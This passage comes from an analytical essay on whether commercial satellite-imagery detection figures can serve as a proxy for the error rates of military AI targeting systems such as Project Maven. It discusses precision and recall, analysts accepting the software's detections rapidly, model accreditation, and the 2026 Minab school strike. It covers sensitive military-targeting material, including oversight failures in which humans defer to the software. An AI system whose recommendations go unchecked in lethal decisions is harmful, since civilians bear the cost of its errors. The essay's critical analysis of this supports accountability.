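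Even at a slower pace than that, checking may already be suffering. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, says Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, or about 200 an hour around the clock. It warns that the ability to cross-check is "quietly eroding". Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described a quick rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept." when agreeing with the software.

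That account does not prove that the officer made mistakes. The novices who checked Chinese missile sites also worked very fast and made few mistakes. The account does not include the share of false alarms the officer would have accepted, which is the figure that matters.

The table sets out how each difference should change military errors compared with a commercial figure for software alone.

| Difference | False alarms | Misses |
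|---|---|---|
| Finer classes, such as T-72 and T-90 | More | More |
| Sharper images | Fewer | Fewer |
| Sensors or angles missing from the training data | More | More |
| Hiding and camouflage | Little change | More |
| Decoys | More | Little change |
| Searches of mostly empty ground | More for each real object | Little change |
| Confirmation by an analyst | Fewer | More |
| Other intelligence sources | Fewer | Fewer, if analysts use them to search |
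| Pressure to decide quickly | Probably more | Could go either way |

These effects point in different directions, but they do not necessarily cancel out. The detector discussed earlier has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.84. If the launchers stand in the open and a well-informed analyst accepts 98 per cent of its correct detections and 5 per cent of its false alarms, precision is 0.99 and recall is 0.82. With the decoys and hidden launchers, and an analyst who accepts everything, precision is 0.47 and recall is 0.50, although the commercial figure is the same.

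### The few military figures

The public military figures are quite unlike the commercial ones, but they cannot settle whether commercial figures can stand in for military error rates. The two earliest are both for Maven's analysis of drone video, and they seem to conflict. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus, following Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

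Software can find most objects and still be wrong in most of its detections. If it finds 80 of 100 objects and adds 90 false alarms, it has found 80 per cent of the objects, but 53 per cent of its detections are wrong. In Planet's announcement about Alice Springs, "accuracy" could mean the first of these percentages.

In the Air Force test of 2021, the program's confidence worried Simpson more than its 25 per cent accuracy. The program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". If it gave each of 100 detections a score of 0.9 and about 25 were correct, raising the threshold to 0.85 would have removed none of the errors, and an analyst who trusted the scores would have had no warning of them. Planet's customers face a milder version of this risk when they use its scores in waters unlike those in its test.

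Bloomberg published the best-known comparison in 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the result: Maven identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and human analysts 84 per cent. The human figure equals Planet's recall for ships, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support using commercial figures as a proxy for military error rates.

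Neither number is an error rate for people and software working together. Suppose that each is the share of tanks correctly identified and that people and software make mistakes independently. If a person only confirms what the software found, the team identifies 60 per cent of 84 per cent, or about half the tanks. If the person also searches without the software, and a tank counts as identified when either finds it, the team identifies about 94 per cent. The published figures are consistent with both results because they do not include how people and software work together. They also leave out the number of false alarms.

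Newer official statements are vaguer. NGA lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among Maven's contributions, but it gives no number or test and leaves unclear whether the models have reached that level or are only moving towards it. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that the delay in running Maven's models had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. He said that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, then immediately called speed the best measure of how the year had gone, although a faster model does not necessarily make that distinction more accurately.

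Manson reports that Maven's developers adapted its models to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese warships. A demonstration in the summer of 2025 showed that the models could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer. She argues that the public needs concrete examples of where a model is reliable and where commanders have decided not to rely on one.

In September 2024, NGA started a pilot scheme to accredit models, which examines how a program develops and tests its models and how robust those methods are (NGA, 2024). By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them used in Maven. In 2026 it invited companies to put their models through a 90-day version of the scheme, according to isstracker.pl's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

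Accreditation is good evidence that somebody has examined a model's tests, and it suggests that NGA holds figures it does not publish. But it does not establish an error rate, since two accredited models could have very different recall, and a model that passed on images of airfields might do badly on launchers in a forest. The scheme could eventually make commercial figures more useful as a proxy for military ones. If a company's commercial model and a military one went through the same tests and NGA published both sets of results, outsiders could measure the gap between them directly.

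### The school in Minab

Even an exact error rate for detections would leave out some of the worst mistakes. On 28 February 2026, an American airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

American press reports attribute the attack on an Iranian primary school to faulty intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, relays US officials' account of the events. Years earlier, the Americans had identified the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military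 database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated information.

Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person made the final decision. Palantir, which makes Maven, told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, and EconoTimes describes the role of AI as unresolved.

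If the press accounts are right, better object detection would not have prevented the strike. xView has no class for schools. A detector that drew a perfect box around the school and labelled it "building" would have been scored as correct, both when soldiers used the site and when children did. A reviewer asked only whether the box contained a building would have been right to accept it.

The mistake was in how people and databases identified the building. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay in Noema, argues that people remained in the loop but nobody took the time to check the old data against recent satellite images. Someone who looked at a commercial image and asked what the building was now used for might have caught the mistake. Precision and recall don't measure whether anyone asked that question or how old the last answer was.

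### What commercial evidence can still contribute

The full argument fails, but an outsider can draw some narrower conclusions from the same evidence. One is a rough range for the easiest military case, which is software alone detecting aircraft parked on open airfields. Capella's F1 scores range from 0.57 to 0.82, depending on the type of aircraft. Planet reports 0.82 for aircraft of at least 20 metres, and the best detector that Hurt and colleagues trained on xView also reached 0.82 on RarePlanes.

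The tests differ in their images, classes and rules for a match, so the range is rough, and a military model with sharper images might well exceed it. NGA can also buy the commercial detections, so it need not accept much worse performance on this task than the best commercial product offers. The range is useful mainly for checking extreme claims. An official who says that unreviewed software finds 99 per cent of aircraft with almost no false alarms is claiming far more than any of these tests has shown, and should be able to describe the test behind the claim. The range is no help for hidden launchers or for telling one tank from another.

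Commercial evidence is a firmer basis for predicting the kinds of mistake that military software will make. Shadows, cloud, closely packed vehicles and objects only a few pixels long make detection harder in any overhead image. Models reproduce their labellers' omissions, and processing steps can delete real objects before a reviewer sees them. Two of the military cases match weaknesses found in the commercial evidence: changes in the weather made a Maven model worse, and the Air Force's program failed when the sensor and angle changed. An inspector or a legislator could use a list of these problems to decide what to ask, although it would not show how often each mistake happens. The list would also need to include problems that commercial tests do not cover, particularly decoys and out-of-date records.

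The methods of measurement transfer best, because they do not depend on the objects or images being alike. An armed force could withhold labelled images from its developers, as the SMART test team did, and count false alarms per square kilometre. It could mix detections with known answers into those its analysts are asked to confirm, and have other analysts search whole images to estimate how many objects were missed. Pierson calls for part of this, a shared system for testing models across different sensors, with difficult cases and images that do not contain the object. She also says the agencies have little guidance on handling a model's confidence scores or uncertainty.

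Secrecy is an obstacle to publishing the results, because an opponent could use a table of recall by launcher type to decide which launchers to rely on. But an armed force could reveal how many detections it audited, what share of planted false alarms its analysts accepted, and whether that share had risen since the previous year, without naming any weapon type. People with security clearances, such as legislators' staff, could see the rest.
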